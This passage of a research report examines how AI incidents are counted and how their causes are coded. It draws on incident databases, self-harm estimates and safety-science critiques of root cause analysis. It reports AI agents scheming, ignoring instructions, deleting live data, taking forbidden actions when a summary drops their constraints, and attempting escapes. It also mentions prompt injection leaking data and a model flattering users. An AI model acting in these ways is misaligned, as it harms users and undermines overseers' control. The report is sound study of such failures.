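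The 3 percent figure probably understates prompt injection's share of real harms, but the pool can't be used to estimate by how much. The most frequent harm in the wild was data loss, with 32 cases, and the owner of a deleted database usually finds out quickly. In the demonstrations, prompt injection most often disclosed data, in 44 of the 76 cases. A victim whose data has leaked may never learn of it, and the attacker has reason to keep it secret.

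The mix of incidents in the pool also changed quickly. Incidents involving an attacker rose only from 50 in 2025 to 59 in the first ten months of 2026, while those without one rose from 13 to 77. Agents may have made more mistakes because more people were using them for consequential work. Developers may also have published more of their own test results, and users may have become more willing to report agents' mistakes. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their catalogue probably over-represents the kinds of incident that people write about.

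### Incidents gathered from social media

Researchers can collect users' own posts instead of relying on the press. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) collected posts about "scheming", which they define as the covert pursuit of goals that an AI system's users or developers did not intend. They also included related behaviour, such as ignoring a direct instruction. They argued that news-based databases would miss most of these events, which are often technical and seldom injure anyone.

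Researchers searched the social network X for posts that mentioned AI, contained a word suggesting scheming or shock, and included an image or a link to a shared conversation. The search returned 3.39 million posts from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026. A language model discarded those that were clearly irrelevant, leaving 183,420 reports. A second model scored the evidence in each report from 0 to 9, where 5 meant that scheming or something like it was a more plausible explanation than an ordinary error. Of these reports, 895 scored 5 or higher, and merging duplicates left 698 incidents.

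The number of incidents rose 4.9-fold, from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last. The number of reports that passed the first model rose only 1.7-fold, from about 31,000 to 53,000. So the share of these reports with credible evidence of scheming-related behaviour roughly tripled, from 0.2 to 0.6 percent.

This is good evidence against the simplest sceptical explanation, that people were just talking about scheming more. If that were all, incidents and reports should have grown at about the same rate. The share still does not show that AI systems had become more inclined to scheme, because it is a share of posts, not of uses of AI. If people used agents two and a half times as much in the last month as in the first, and were twice as likely to post a screenshot when one misbehaved, credible incidents would have increased fivefold with no change in the agents' behaviour. If jokes and vague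 complaints about scheming increased less than that, the share would have risen too.

Wider use of agents and changes in reporting may well have contributed to the rise from 2 to 10 incidents a day. Several new agent products, including the open-source framework OpenClaw, came out over the same months. Agents that run a series of commands also leave logs, and a screenshot of a log is more convincing than a user's description of what went wrong. Shaffer Shane and colleagues list wider use of agents, more capable models, changes in reporting and a greater propensity to scheme as possible explanations. To estimate propensity, they would need to know how many interactions gave a model the opportunity to scheme but did not lead to scheming. Their statistical tests show that the rise was far too large to be a chance fluctuation, but they don't show which of these explanations is right, because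 any of them could produce such a rise.

Many users of X are technology professionals, so incidents collected from posts there probably over-represent coding agents and under-represent uses in healthcare or education. Employees often cannot share what happens on their company's systems, and less technical users may not recognise that something unusual has happened. The AIID contained only a small fraction of the incidents that the researchers found, so two collections of harm from AI can have little in common.

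Later figures suggest that the rise was not steady. The newspaper Eastern Eye reports that the Loss of Control Observatory, a UK government-backed project that defines incidents similarly, recorded more than 300 in July 2026, almost twice as many as in June. June's total was therefore probably not far above 150, about half the 319 recorded between February and March. If the methods were comparable, the monthly number fell and then recovered in July. New models might explain some of this, but changes in what people post seem at least as likely to.

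### More entries, less harm per conversation

Mengesha and colleagues tried to separate the three quantities for the self-harm cases they had also looked for in the OECD's monitor. They defined exposure as the number of conversations in which American users sought support from a chatbot about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They counted a conversation as harmful if the chatbot encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it, whether or not the user was later injured.

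The AIID had 2 matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. Both 2024 entries were individual suicides. The 2025 entries were six individual cases, three safety tests and three general stories about the problem. Entries therefore increased sixfold, but individual cases increased threefold. A language model estimated the number of harms described in each entry, and its total for 2025 was between 10,014 and 110,025, nearly all from two of the general stories.

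The researchers then estimated exposure and harm from other sources:

1. From published user numbers and market shares, they calculated that weekly chatbot users in the United States rose from about 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025.
2. OpenAI had reported that about 0.15 percent of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Applied to all chatbot users, this gave about 4 million relevant conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.
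3. OpenAI had also published comparisons of how its models handled difficult conversations of this kind. The researchers inferred that about 60 percent of responses were undesirable until July 2025, 20 percent in August and September, and 8 percent from October.
4. They multiplied the number of relevant conversations in each month by the rate of undesirable responses. This gave 2.4 million harmful conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.

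Estimated harm thus grew by a factor of about 1.7 and exposure by a factor of about 3, so harm per exposure fell to roughly 56% of its former level. The chatbots had become safer per conversation, although the total number of harmful conversations had risen by 1.6 million.

These estimates make it possible to break down the increase in AIID entries:

6 ≈ 3 × 0.56 × 3.6

The number of entries per harmful conversation grew by a factor of 3.6, or 1.8 if only individual cases are counted. Both figures are rough because there were just two entries in 2024, but they suggest that harmful conversations had become more likely to lead to an entry in the database, plausibly because of lawsuits and prominent news stories about chatbots and suicide. Someone who relied on the entries would have seen a sixfold increase and might have concluded that chatbots were becoming more dangerous.

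The calculation depends on several assumptions:

- The 0.15 percent figure, which OpenAI published in October 2025, applied throughout both years and to every company's chatbots.
- Other chatbots responded about as well as OpenAI's and improved at the same time. This became more important as OpenAI's share of users fell from around 80 to around 60 percent.
- People used the default model, and it did as well in long conversations as OpenAI's figures implied.
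- Each affected user had one relevant conversation a week.
- Conversations were equivalent regardless of the user's age, although most of the prominent suicide cases involve teenagers.

Doubling the number of users in every month would leave harm per exposure unchanged, because the harm estimate is the exposure estimate multiplied by a rate of undesirable responses. The fall to 0.56 comes almost entirely from OpenAI's assessment of its own models. If other companies' chatbots improved less, harm per exposure fell less than estimated.

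Mengesha and colleagues describe their confidence as medium. They ran a simulation that allowed for errors of about a factor of 2 in the harm estimates and 1.5 in the exposure estimates. Exposure rose and harm per exposure fell in 59 percent of the simulated cases. Both rose in 10 percent, and the trends were too weak to classify in the remaining 32 percent.

### When biases cancel

Incomplete data can still reveal a trend. Mengesha and colleagues argue that stable biases cancel out when an analyst compares two periods using the same method. The ratio between the counts in the two periods is

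*N*<sub>2</sub> / *N*<sub>1</sub> = (*E*<sub>2</sub> / *E*<sub>1</sub>) × (*h*<sub>2</sub> / *h*<sub>1</sub>) × (*p*<sub>2</sub> / *p*<sub>1</sub>)

If the database picks up 1 percent of a certain harm in both periods, a doubling of the count reflects a doubling of the harm. This is a good reason to trust trends more than totals. The analyst would still need data on exposure to find out whether the systems had become more dangerous.

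Recording rates for AI incidents probably do change, as they seem to have in the self-harm case. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), which sets out a plan for insuring AI agents, describes two opposing pressures on the AIID. Public attention to AI brings in more reports, but individual failures attract less coverage as the technology becomes routine. The paper treats growing under-reporting as much the stronger effect, but this is a suspicion rather than a measured result. The numbers AI companies publish are no more stable, because they depend on how much a company invests in detection and what it decides to count.

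*The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* cites research showing that news attention per fatal aviation accident rose between 1996 and 2017, even as such accidents became rarer. It also cites a study of American commercial aviation in which accidents helped to predict later voluntary reports. If AI incidents follow the same pattern, one shocking case will lead people to report others that they would previously have ignored. A larger share of incidents would then be recorded just after serious harm, so a single disaster could look like the start of a rise in incidents.

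Even when recording rates are stable, a change in the mix of causes can make the number of recorded incidents fall while the true total rises. In the earlier example, suppose that incidents from cause X double to 1,800 and those from cause Y halve to 50, so the true total rises from 1,000 to 1,850. With the same recording rates of 1 percent for X and 20 percent for Y, the database would contain 18 incidents from X and 10 from Y, one fewer in total than before. An analyst can avoid misreading the trend by tracking each cause separately, provided that the labels are reliable.

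Some of these problems have partial remedies. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) proposes a model that divides counts by a measure of exposure and allows for reporting delays, which can last months and make recent periods look safer than they were. It also uses Google search data to adjust for changes in public attention. This is the riskiest of the three adjustments because people search for news about chatbots partly because a chatbot has hurt someone, so removing the effect of attention could also remove part of a real increase in harm. For harms that are very common, or too private for people to report, Mengesha and colleagues recommend surveys and data from the companies that run the systems.

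## Coding one cause per incident

Coding only one cause per incident would distort the picture of causes even in a collection that contained every AI incident. The practice is common because it makes a collection easy to use. Each incident falls into one category, so the categories add up to 100 percent and fit in a pie chart, and every incident appears to have one responsible party. MIT's tracker allows one category per field, and Wang and colleagues gave each incident in their catalogue one root cause.

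Researchers often assign one cause to each failed run of a multi-agent system, in which several AI agents share a task. For the benchmark in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), three annotators discussed each log until they all agreed on one responsible agent and one decisive step. This procedure guarantees unanimous labels even when two readings are equally defensible. According to *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), a survey of this research, such failures often result from several interacting stages, and methods that look for a single cause tend to mistake a later symptom for it.

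### Sufficient causes and their components

Epidemiologists have long dealt with outcomes that have several causes. Kenneth Rothman published an influential model of such outcomes in 1976, and *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology* (Rothman and Greenland, 2005) explains it with a light switch. People think of the switch as the cause of the light because it is usually the last factor to act, but the light also needs a power supply, good wiring and a working bulb.

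In Rothman's model, a sufficient cause is a set of conditions, none of them superfluous, that inevitably produces the outcome. Each condition is a component cause. The same kind of harm can have several sufficient causes, and a component can belong to more than one of them. Removing one component disables every sufficient cause that contains it, so people can prevent harm without knowing all the components.

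The wrong address, the hasty approval and the password's broad access were components of one sufficient cause of the deletion of the customer records. Another company might lose its records through a different set of components, such as an unreliable model and a missing approval step.

Suppose an agent's instructions forbid it to change a live database, but this rule sometimes goes missing. Some copies of the agent also have a password that opens the live database. Researchers run the agent 1,000 times in each of the four possible situations and record how often it deletes live data (the numbers are invented):

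| | Password opens test database only | Password also opens live database |
|---|---|---|
| Rule present | 0% | 0% |
| Rule missing | 0% | 30% |

All 300 deletions occurred in the runs with both factors. Either restoring the rule or narrowing the password's access would have prevented all of them. Each factor is therefore responsible for 100 percent of the deletions, and the two shares add up to 200 percent because every deletion counts towards both.

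An analyst who wants the shares to add up to 100 percent has to divide the deletions between the causes, but the data fit a 50–50 split no better than a 90–10 split. Either split would also mislead anyone trying to prevent deletions. The 50–50 split suggests that a password with narrower access would still allow 150 deletions, when it would prevent them all.

The other 700 runs with both factors ended without a deletion, so the sufficient cause must include at least one component that the researchers did not record. Perhaps the agent deleted data only when its disk was nearly full.

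The shares of cases attributed to each factor can add up to more than 100 percent, even when each factor does some harm alone. Rothman and Greenland give hypothetical rates of head and neck cancer per 100,000 people per year: 1 for people who neither smoke nor drink, 3 for drinkers, 4 for smokers, and 12 for people who do both. In the last group, smoking accounts for 9 of every 12 cases (75 percent) and alcohol for 8 (67 percent). The sum of such shares has no upper limit. *The causal pie model*, which applies Rothman's ideas to biology, lists five things that a household light needs and concludes that the system contains "500% causality".

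The shares of cases attributed to different causes can add up to more than 100 percent, because one case can have several causes. Scientists have overlooked this before. In the 1970s, an unpublished paper by US government scientists attributed as much as 40 percent of cancer to exposures at work. Some critics objected that smoking, diet, alcohol and other causes left much less than 40 percent. Rothman and Greenland point out that this objection works only if each case of cancer has a single cause. Someone who reads that human error caused 70 percent of AI incidents, and concludes that better design could prevent at most 30 percent, makes the same mistake.

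A factor also appears stronger when the other conditions it needs to cause an incident are more common. In the invented example, if 10 percent of a company's agents had the broad password, losing the rule would raise the average risk of a deletion by 3 percentage points. If 90 percent had it, the increase would be 27 points, although the mechanism would be the same.

A component that never varies can be overlooked. Rothman and Greenland describe a breed of fowl that develops yellow legs only if it eats yellow corn. A farmer who feeds only yellow corn to several breeds sees yellow legs in just one of them and concludes that the trait is genetic, while a farmer who keeps only that breed and feeds some of the birds white corn concludes that the cause is diet. Similarly, a company whose agents all had the broad password could easily conclude that missing rules were the only cause of its deletions.

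### An experiment with three factors

Incident reports seldom allow such a comparison, but an experiment can create every combination of factors. Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Boundary*, gave AI agents legitimate office and software tasks in a simulated environment and varied three factors independently:

- **Goal pressure.** The instructions added urgency, such as an approaching release deadline.
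- **Weakened constraints.** Partway through the task, a summary replaced the agent's full history. It kept the goal and the progress so far but left out what the agent was not allowed to do.
- **Unsafe opportunity.** Once the agent had completed some permitted steps, it gained access to a tool that could carry out a forbidden action. It could still finish properly without using the tool.

A run counted as a loss of control only if an unauthorised action changed the simulated environment. In one task, the agent had to prepare a plan for returning a failed website service to an earlier version, but was not allowed to carry it out. If a preliminary check failed, it had to wait for the person in charge. One model changed the live service after reading a summary that omitted these limits, but asked for permission when the summary included them.

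The main experiment covered five models, six kinds of task and all eight combinations of the three factors, with five repetitions of each, for a total of 1,200 runs. These are the results with both levels of goal pressure combined, based on 300 runs per row:

| Constraints | Unsafe opportunity | Runs with loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | No | 0% |
| Intact | Yes | 9.33% |
| Weakened | No | 0% |
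| Weakened | Yes | 55% |

The two zeros were inevitable because the agents in those rows had no means of taking a forbidden action. Only the two rows with an unsafe opportunity can show the effect of weakened constraints, which raised the rate about sixfold. Goal pressure mattered less. When the other two factors were present, it raised the rate from 49.3 to 60.7 percent, though one of the five models did slightly better under pressure.

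Among the runs with weakened constraints and an unsafe opportunity, removing the opportunity would prevent all the losses of control. Restoring the constraints would cut the rate from 55 to 9.33 percent, preventing 83 percent of them. The two shares add up to 183 percent.

Ying and colleagues then tried ten new kinds of task with all three factors present. Agents lost control in 62 percent of 250 runs. When the researchers repeated these runs with the constraints intact but kept the pressure and the dangerous tool, the rate was zero. In these tasks, as in the invented database example, removing either factor was enough to prevent all the harm.

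The researchers used the last 100 of the study's 1,800 runs to test whether summarising was itself harmful, choosing the four tasks in which agents had lost control most often. Agents had lost control in 87 percent of runs with summaries that omitted the constraints, but the rate was again zero with summaries that kept them.

Ying and colleagues call the loss of constraints "a root cause". It passes the but-for test, but so does the dangerous tool. There is good reason to concentrate on the constraints, because agents often need powerful tools, whereas keeping a few sentences in a summary takes almost no effort. This makes the missing constraints easier to fix but does not make them a larger cause. Other components must matter too, because the rate in the ten new tasks ranged from 20 to 100 percent between tasks and from 30 to 92 percent between models.

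To check whether two factors act together, Pearce and Greenland (2023), in *On causal and preventive interdependence*, compare the risk with both factors to the risk expected from adding their separate effects. In the main experiment, the separate effects add up to 9.33 percent, but the observed risk with both factors is 55 percent, which is 45.7 points higher. If neither factor ever prevents harm, an excess like this means that some failures needed both. The absence of an excess would not rule out such failures, because cases in which either factor is enough can mask them.

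A collection of incidents doesn't allow this check, because it leaves out the runs that ended without harm. A researcher could at least see that the two factors occurred together in 165 of the experiment's 193 losses of control, but only if coders recorded both factors for each incident instead of a single cause.

Causes also overlap in rebuilt incidents. Wang and colleagues took 208 runs in which an agent had caused harm and returned the model to the moment before its first harmful step. They changed one thing, for example by removing the task's request for that step or adding a warning, and let the model choose again five times. They counted a change as revealing a cause if it at least halved the rate of harm and a neutral note of the same length did not. They identified at least one cause in 118 runs, and those runs had an average of about 1.75 causes. Recording only one cause per run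 would have discarded many that the researchers had demonstrated.

### The agent's attempt and the environment's response

For an agent to cause unauthorised harm, it has to try something it should not do, and its surroundings have to let the attempt succeed. Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, expresses this as

*e* = *a* · *b*

Here *a* is the probability that the agent attempts an action outside its permitted scope at a given point in a run, *b* is the probability that such an attempt takes effect, and *e* is the resulting probability of what Bouke calls an escape. If *a* is 20 percent and *b* is 50 percent, *e* is 10 percent. Halving either *a* or *b* reduces *e* to 5 percent.

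The formula applies to one attempt at a time. If an agent with an *e* of 10 percent had ten chances to escape, and nothing else ended the run, it would escape in about 65 percent of runs. Halving *e* would lower this to about 40 percent.

Looking only at successful escapes can make the wrong agent seem more dangerous. Bouke cites one study in which a model attempted prohibited actions in 82 percent of runs and succeeded in 41 percent. In another study, a model did so in 23 of 25 runs (92 percent) but succeeded in only 3 (12 percent). The second model tried more often but would have produced far fewer incidents per run. Coders who attribute every incident to the agent's behaviour would miss this difference, and the reports on the 22 incidents that Bouke audited omit the number of failed attempts, which could have revealed it.

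A product has no natural division into shares, and neither does the effect of a pair of component causes. Suppose the escape probability is *a* times *b*, and *a* doubles from 10 to 20 percent while *b* doubles from 20 to 40 percent. The escape probability then rises from 2 to 8 percent, an increase of 6 percentage points. Either change alone would have added 2 points. The remaining 2 points occur only because both changes happened, so they cannot be assigned to either one alone.

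Bouke warns that the formula does not cleanly separate the agent's contribution from the environment's. How often an agent attempts something depends on the tools it can see and on what happened when earlier attempts failed. The chance of success also depends on which action the agent chooses. If a company tightened its permissions and halved *b*, a persistent agent might make more attempts, and *e* would fall by less than half. If the agent instead gave up after the first refusal, *e* would fall by more than half.

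The formula is still useful for deciding who can act. Developers have most influence over *a*, through training and instructions, while the organisations that run agents have most influence over *b*, through permissions, passwords and isolation from other systems. Explanations of incidents often involve both. According to Bouke, OpenAI attributed the Hugging Face breach to impossible tasks in its evaluation, the models' persistence and messages between agents. In coding the environment, Bouke adds open network access, exposed or shared credentials, and permissions on a live resource. A database that records only one cause per incident would have to omit most of these factors.

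### How the selection rule decides the finding

When several factors were necessary for an incident, coders need a rule for choosing one. If a report named more than one cause, Wang and colleagues' labellers chose the one "closest to the agent's decision". An agent that deleted the wrong database therefore received the label "wrong target", even if its task had been unclear. Labellers could use "unchecked authority" only if no other label fitted. That label covers a missing confirmation or limit.

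*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a guide for software engineers, recommends almost the opposite: choosing the first upstream failure that a run's log can support. A third rule might favour organisational causes, on the grounds that companies can change their policies more easily than they can prevent every individual mistake. Accident investigators face a similar choice when they decide how far back to trace a cause.

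The three rules give different results for the deleted customer records:

| Rule | Recorded cause | Likely owner of the fix |
|---|---|---|
| Closest to the agent's decision | The agent acted on the wrong target | The agent's developer |
| First upstream failure in the log | The engineer pasted the wrong address | The engineer's team |
| Organisational cause, if there is one | The company issued a password with too much access | The company's security staff |

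Three analysts who each record one cause for the same accident could choose the AI agent, its user or company policy, and all three entries would be true. If the same accident happened at 100 companies, one analyst's database would attribute every case to AI agents, another's to their users and the third's to company policy. Their charts would show different causes even if the analysts agreed on every fact.

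Wang and colleagues' rule suits their purpose of testing what makes an agent take a harmful action, but it limits what readers can conclude from their totals. For example, a confirmation step or a tighter limit might have prevented many of the "wrong target" incidents, but the rule kept those incidents out of the "unchecked authority" count. That count therefore doesn't measure how many incidents such a step would have prevented. The labels are also a poor guide to how easily an incident could happen again. When Wang and colleagues ran current models on rebuilt incidents, differences between root causes explained only 18 percent of the variation in how often harm occurred.

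In *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025), two researchers coded 202 privacy and ethics incidents from the AIAAIC repository and could record several causes for each. They found organisational causes in 58 percent of incidents, human causes in 34 percent, technical causes in 12 percent, developers' decisions in 5 percent and governmental causes in 4 percent. These figures add up to 113 percent because some incidents had more than one cause, even though 15 had no information about causes. This scheme can record both causes of a deepfake scam in which someone abuses an AI tool and a social media platform has no effective policy against the result.

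These percentages cannot show whether organisational causes matter more in general than the agent failures Wang and colleagues catalogued, because the two studies covered very different incidents and the AIAAIC study counted legal non-compliance and a lack of informed consent as organisational causes. But the AIAAIC totals can show how much a selection rule could matter within a single set of codes.

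The researchers assigned broad categories 229 times across the 187 incidents with a known cause, because some incidents had more than one. If they had kept one category per incident and always preferred an organisational cause, 63 percent of these incidents would have been organisational. If they had chosen an organisational cause only as a last resort, the share could have been as low as 40 percent, depending on which categories overlapped. The difference would come entirely from the rule for choosing a category, because the incidents and the original codes would be the same.

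### Single labels and their alternatives

Single labels are quick to assign and easy to search, and each incident counts toward only one category. They can also make one team clearly responsible for a repair, whereas a long list of causes may leave each team waiting for another to act. Rothman's model gives some support for focusing a repair on one cause, since removing one necessary component is enough to stop a particular mechanism.

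This defence works best if coders choose the factor that someone can most easily remove. The factor closest to the agent's decision may be hard to change, while limiting what a password gives access to may take five minutes. Single labels are safer for sorting incidents than for estimating how much harm a remedy would prevent. An organisation that publishes totals based on single labels should state next to them how its coders chose each cause.

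Assigning multiple causes to an incident preserves more of what coders know. *VerifyMAS* (2026), which presents a method for explaining failures in multi-agent systems, allows several responsible agents but requires reasonably strong evidence that each one contributed. An agent that followed a faulty agent's instructions does not count unless its own action also contributed. Without such limits, a thorough coder could list dozens of factors and a hurried one only two, so the totals would partly reflect how much effort each coder made.

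When an incident has two labels, the coding also needs to show whether both causes acted together or the coder was unsure which one applied. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes recording a set of plausible failure points, each with its reasons, because experts can reasonably disagree about where a run went wrong. Recording several plausible failure points is different from finding that several factors were all necessary.

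Weights let a chart show several causes for an incident while counting the incident only once. Coders could give each of two causes half a point, or base the weights on experimental data. In the experiment by Ying and colleagues, an unsafe opportunity raised the rate of lost control by an average of 32.2 percentage points, and weakened constraints raised it by an average of 22.8. These increases add up to the 55 percent rate with both factors present, which gives weights of 59 and 41 percent. The experiment implies that restoring constraints would prevent 83 percent of these failures, but a reader might misread the weight to mean 41 percent.

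**Factor-by-factor coding** avoids dividing responsibility. Coders go through a fixed list and record whether each factor was present, absent or unknown. They then judge separately whether the harm would probably have been avoided without it. For the deleted customer records, part of the list might look like this:

| Factor | Present? | Harm probably avoided without it? |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong address in the request | Yes | Yes |
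| Approval without a careful check | Yes | Yes |
| Password with access to live data | Yes | Yes |
| Older model | Yes | No |
| No approval step | No | Not applicable |

The second column keeps coders from treating an incidental feature, such as the older model, as a cause just because it was present. Recording absences also helps, because a blank could mean that a factor was absent, that the report did not mention it, or that the coder never looked. Researchers can use the first column to describe ordinary, harmless runs too, and then compare how common each combination is in those runs and in the incidents.

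This method takes more work, and a short news story may leave most of the list marked "unknown". The second column also depends on the coder's judgement about what would have happened otherwise. But the record would show which parts of the explanation came from evidence and which were missing, and a later researcher could apply any selection rule to it. Researchers cannot recover the factors a coder left out from a single label.

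## The safety-science critique of root cause analysis

Investigators in many industries use root cause analysis to choose the cause of an accident, and the EU's plans for AI incident reports use the same term. Safety researchers have long criticised the method. Much of their evidence comes from hospitals, where investigators, unlike most people who classify AI incidents, can interview those involved and read the records.

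### How the analysis works

Engineers use the term "root cause analysis" broadly. *Root Cause Analysis* (Ladkin, 2012) applies it to the process by which engineers try to explain an event causally. One use is quality control. If only 80 percent of a production line's items pass inspection, engineers want to know why so they can raise the rate to 99.9 percent. They can compare good items with bad ones and check whether the rate rises after a repair. Someone investigating a single accident has no such stream of comparable cases.

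Hospitals borrowed the method from high-risk industries such as aviation. A typical analysis has four steps:

1. A team reads the records, interviews staff and puts the events on a timeline.
2. The team asks why the harm happened, then why that cause was present, and so on. The "five whys" technique gets its name from the idea that about five rounds are enough.
3. The team names a root cause, or a few of them.
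4. The team recommends corrective actions.

*Our current approach to root cause analysis* (Kellogg, Hettinger and colleagues, 2017) describes the process at a large American teaching hospital. Six to eight people met once or twice, usually interviewed those involved, and agreed on a report by email and phone, all within 30 to 60 days of the event. If they decided that care had fallen below standard, they had to attribute this to either "systems" or an "individual practitioner", with no separate category for cases in which both had contributed.

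### Eight objections and a wrong lens

*The problem with root cause analysis* (Peerally, Carr and colleagues, 2017) begins with a routine cataract operation in which an experienced surgeon implanted the wrong lens. Staff noticed soon afterwards, and the patient had a second, successful operation. The investigators found that the surgeon had brought one lens into the operating room and an assistant had brought another, which was the wrong one. They blamed the presence of more than one lens and a failure to double-check. The action plan included training, better documentation, a poster about double checks, and a protocol that stressed the surgeon's individual responsibility for selecting the lens.

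A year later, a different surgeon at the same hospital implanted the wrong lens in another patient. This time the surgeon had chosen the lens. The plan had relied on the surgeon to catch errors, so it offered little protection when the surgeon made one.

Peerally and colleagues raise eight objections to the way hospitals use root cause analysis. The first is that its name implies an accident has one or a few root causes. Timelines and repeated "why" questions encourage this view because they produce a single sequence of events and leave out other contributing factors.

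Critics also doubt the quality of the investigations. Hospital teams have to reconstruct events from records, rotas and interviews with people who may not want to talk. In aviation, specialists in interviewing and human error do this work, whereas hospitals mostly leave it to local staff. Only some teams involve the patient's family.

Under the heading "political hijack", the paper describes how deadlines and loyalties shape the findings. Finishing the report becomes the goal, and investigators may stop once they have found a cause that suits everyone. *Root Cause Analysis Gone Wrong* (Peerally and Dixon-Woods, 2018) discusses an extreme case. An anaesthetist gave a kidney transplant patient 30,000 units of a blood-thinning drug instead of 3,000, and the patient lost the new kidney. An influential surgeon blamed the anaesthetist, who was then dismissed by his department chief. The investigation's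 conclusions covered only the anaesthetist's conduct, and the hospital did nothing else to prevent another tenfold overdose.

The corrective actions are often poor. Teams tend to settle for reminders when the problem is badly designed equipment or procedures, and some remedies create new risks, a problem safety researchers call risk migration. Peerally and colleagues also cite estimates that hospitals implement only 45 to 70 percent of the recommended actions.

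Another weakness is that staff who reported an incident, or who could face the same situation, may never hear what the investigators found, and some lose faith in reporting as a result.

Hospitals usually analyse each incident separately and keep the results to themselves. They may spend heavily on preventing an exact repeat of one rare event while the conditions behind it continue to cause other incidents. A department might also miss a product design flaw in its own incident that would stand out in incidents from twenty hospitals.

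The seventh objection concerns blame. Hospitals promise "no-blame" investigations, but staff know that disciplinary and legal proceedings continue alongside them. Investigators in other industries do not set out to assign blame, but they do not ignore serious misconduct. Some hospitals use decision charts to separate acceptable from unacceptable conduct, and Peerally and colleagues think these charts can hide how messy the circumstances were.

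Finally, many organisations may contribute to an accident without any of them being responsible for the outcome. Investigators of a hospital accident therefore tend to assign the fix to the hospital, which may be unable to make it because it doesn't control other organisations, such as equipment suppliers.

The objections to the name and to studying incidents one at a time apply to the method itself. Most of the other objections are to how hospitals carry it out, and a hospital could address several of them by using independent, trained investigators. Peerally and colleagues still call the approach promising. They recommend professional investigators, a clearer role for patients, analysis of many incidents together, and more effort to find hazards before anyone is hurt.

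### Where investigators stop

In *Event analysis and the problem of causality*, the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen gave the standard account of where investigators stop asking "why". He argued that the causes people identify after an accident depend on a pragmatic "stop-rule". Investigators stop when the evidence runs out, or when they reach either a familiar kind of failure that seems to explain the event or something they know how to fix.

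Human error is an especially convenient place to stop an investigation because everyone recognises it and retraining is a ready remedy. Neither reason is a fact about the accident. The missed double check in the lens case was a familiar kind of error with a ready remedy, but an investigator who knew how to redesign the delivery of lenses to operating rooms might have looked further.

Jonas Lundberg, Carl Rollenhagen and Erik Hollnagel compared accident investigation manuals and found that each was based on an accident model, a set of assumptions about how accidents happen. Investigators who follow a manual find the kinds of cause that its model includes, which the researchers summed up as "what you look for is what you find". In later interviews, Swedish investigators told them that many analyses stop at "preventable causes", those with a practical remedy. That is reasonable for choosing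 a repair, but a collection of such reports would under-represent causes that nobody knew how to fix.

*One event, three investigations* (Wrigstad, Bergström and Gustafson, 2017) examines how three Swedish bodies investigated the same death. In October 2010 a hospital moved a heart patient from one intensive care unit to another overnight because it was short of beds. Staff in the second unit did not set the monitor to detect the patient's temporary pacemaker. A nurse on a routine check later found the patient lifeless.

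| Investigating body | Time taken | Length of report | Causal factors named | Factors outside the hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The hospital | 4 months | 14 pages | 4 | 0 |
| The health regulator | 24 months | 18 pages | None of its own | 0 |
| The national accident authority | 33 months | 81 pages | 4 | 0 |

All eight factors, including a rushed handover and poor knowledge of the monitoring system, fell within the roughly six hours between the transfer and the death. The accident authority had evidence that pointed to earlier causes. The same unit had filed 17 reports about cardiac monitoring between 2006 and 2012, and the monitor's manual was 366 pages long. Its investigators still concentrated on management and staff conduct, and did not pursue how people and equipment worked together.

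More time and money therefore did not produce a different kind of explanation. However, the three investigations were not independent. The Swedish authorities normally use the hospital's own report as a main source, so some of the agreement may have come from that report. Wrigstad and colleagues also have their own accident model, which directs attention to wider causes, so the "what you look for" principle applies to them too.

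### From latent conditions to failures of control

The psychologist James Reason distinguished active failures, the errors of people closest to the harm, from latent conditions, weaknesses that may have existed for years. In his "Swiss cheese" model, an organisation's defences are slices with holes in them, and an accident happens when the holes line up. In the transplant case, the anaesthetist's wrong dose was the active failure, and Peerally and Dixon-Woods suggest poor design as a latent condition. Dismissing the anaesthetist did not remove that condition, so the next anaesthetist would face it too.

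The sociologist Charles Perrow was more pessimistic. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argued that some systems are so complex that small failures combine in ways nobody foresees, and so tightly coupled that one failure sets off the next before anyone can intervene. In his view, serious accidents are a normal, if rare, result of how such systems are built. An investigator might find only minor faults, none of which would look dangerous alone. The OpenAI update that made GPT-4o flatter users may have been a mild example.

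Perrow's argument still allows simple analysis for some systems. A chain of "why" questions may be adequate for a broken pump, for example. *Study on Developments in Accident Investigation Methods* (Hollnagel and Speziali, 2008) uses the two properties to sort investigation methods by the systems they suit.

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, rejects the chain of events as the basic model of accidents. Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* treats the selection of events for a chain as subjective and criticises the neglect of systemic factors. Leveson's alternative is STAMP, the Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes. Leveson (2020), in *Safety III*, presents safety as an emergent property, arising from the interaction of a system's parts. People, software and institutions keep the system safe by enforcing limits on what it does, and they need feedback to know whether the limits are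 holding. An accident means that this control was inadequate, whether a component broke or every component worked as designed.

CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory) is Leveson's procedure for applying this model to an accident. Investigators identify the limit that failed and draw a diagram of everyone and everything that was supposed to enforce it. For each person or component, they ask what it was responsible for, what information it had, and why its action seemed right at the time. They then look for problems that affect several of them, such as poor communication or a gradual change in working habits.

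The invented case of the deleted customer records shows the difference. There, a "five whys" chain led from the wrong address back to a manager. An investigator who had begun with the hasty approval would have followed another chain and ended elsewhere. A CAST investigator would start from the limit that failed, perhaps that nobody should delete live data without knowing it is live, and would ask questions like these:

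| Part of the system | Questions |
|---|---|
| The agent | Did it have any information that the address was live? Could it check before deleting? |
| The engineer | What did the approval message show her? How many harmless requests had she approved that week? |
| The security staff | What did they believe the password could open? How would they have found out that it opened more? |
| The managers | Did reports of earlier mix-ups between the addresses reach them? |
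| The agent's developer | How did it learn whether users read the approval messages? |

The chain ends in one cause and leaves out the password. CAST has no final "why" and produces a list of weaknesses in control. An investigator still has to decide where to draw the edge of the diagram, so Rasmussen's problem remains, but a reader can at least see who and what the investigator considered.

Critics of root cause analysis do not all agree with one another. Hollnagel has contrasted a new approach, "Safety-II", with his description of how engineers prevent accidents now. Leveson replies that this description bears little or no resemblance to what engineers do.

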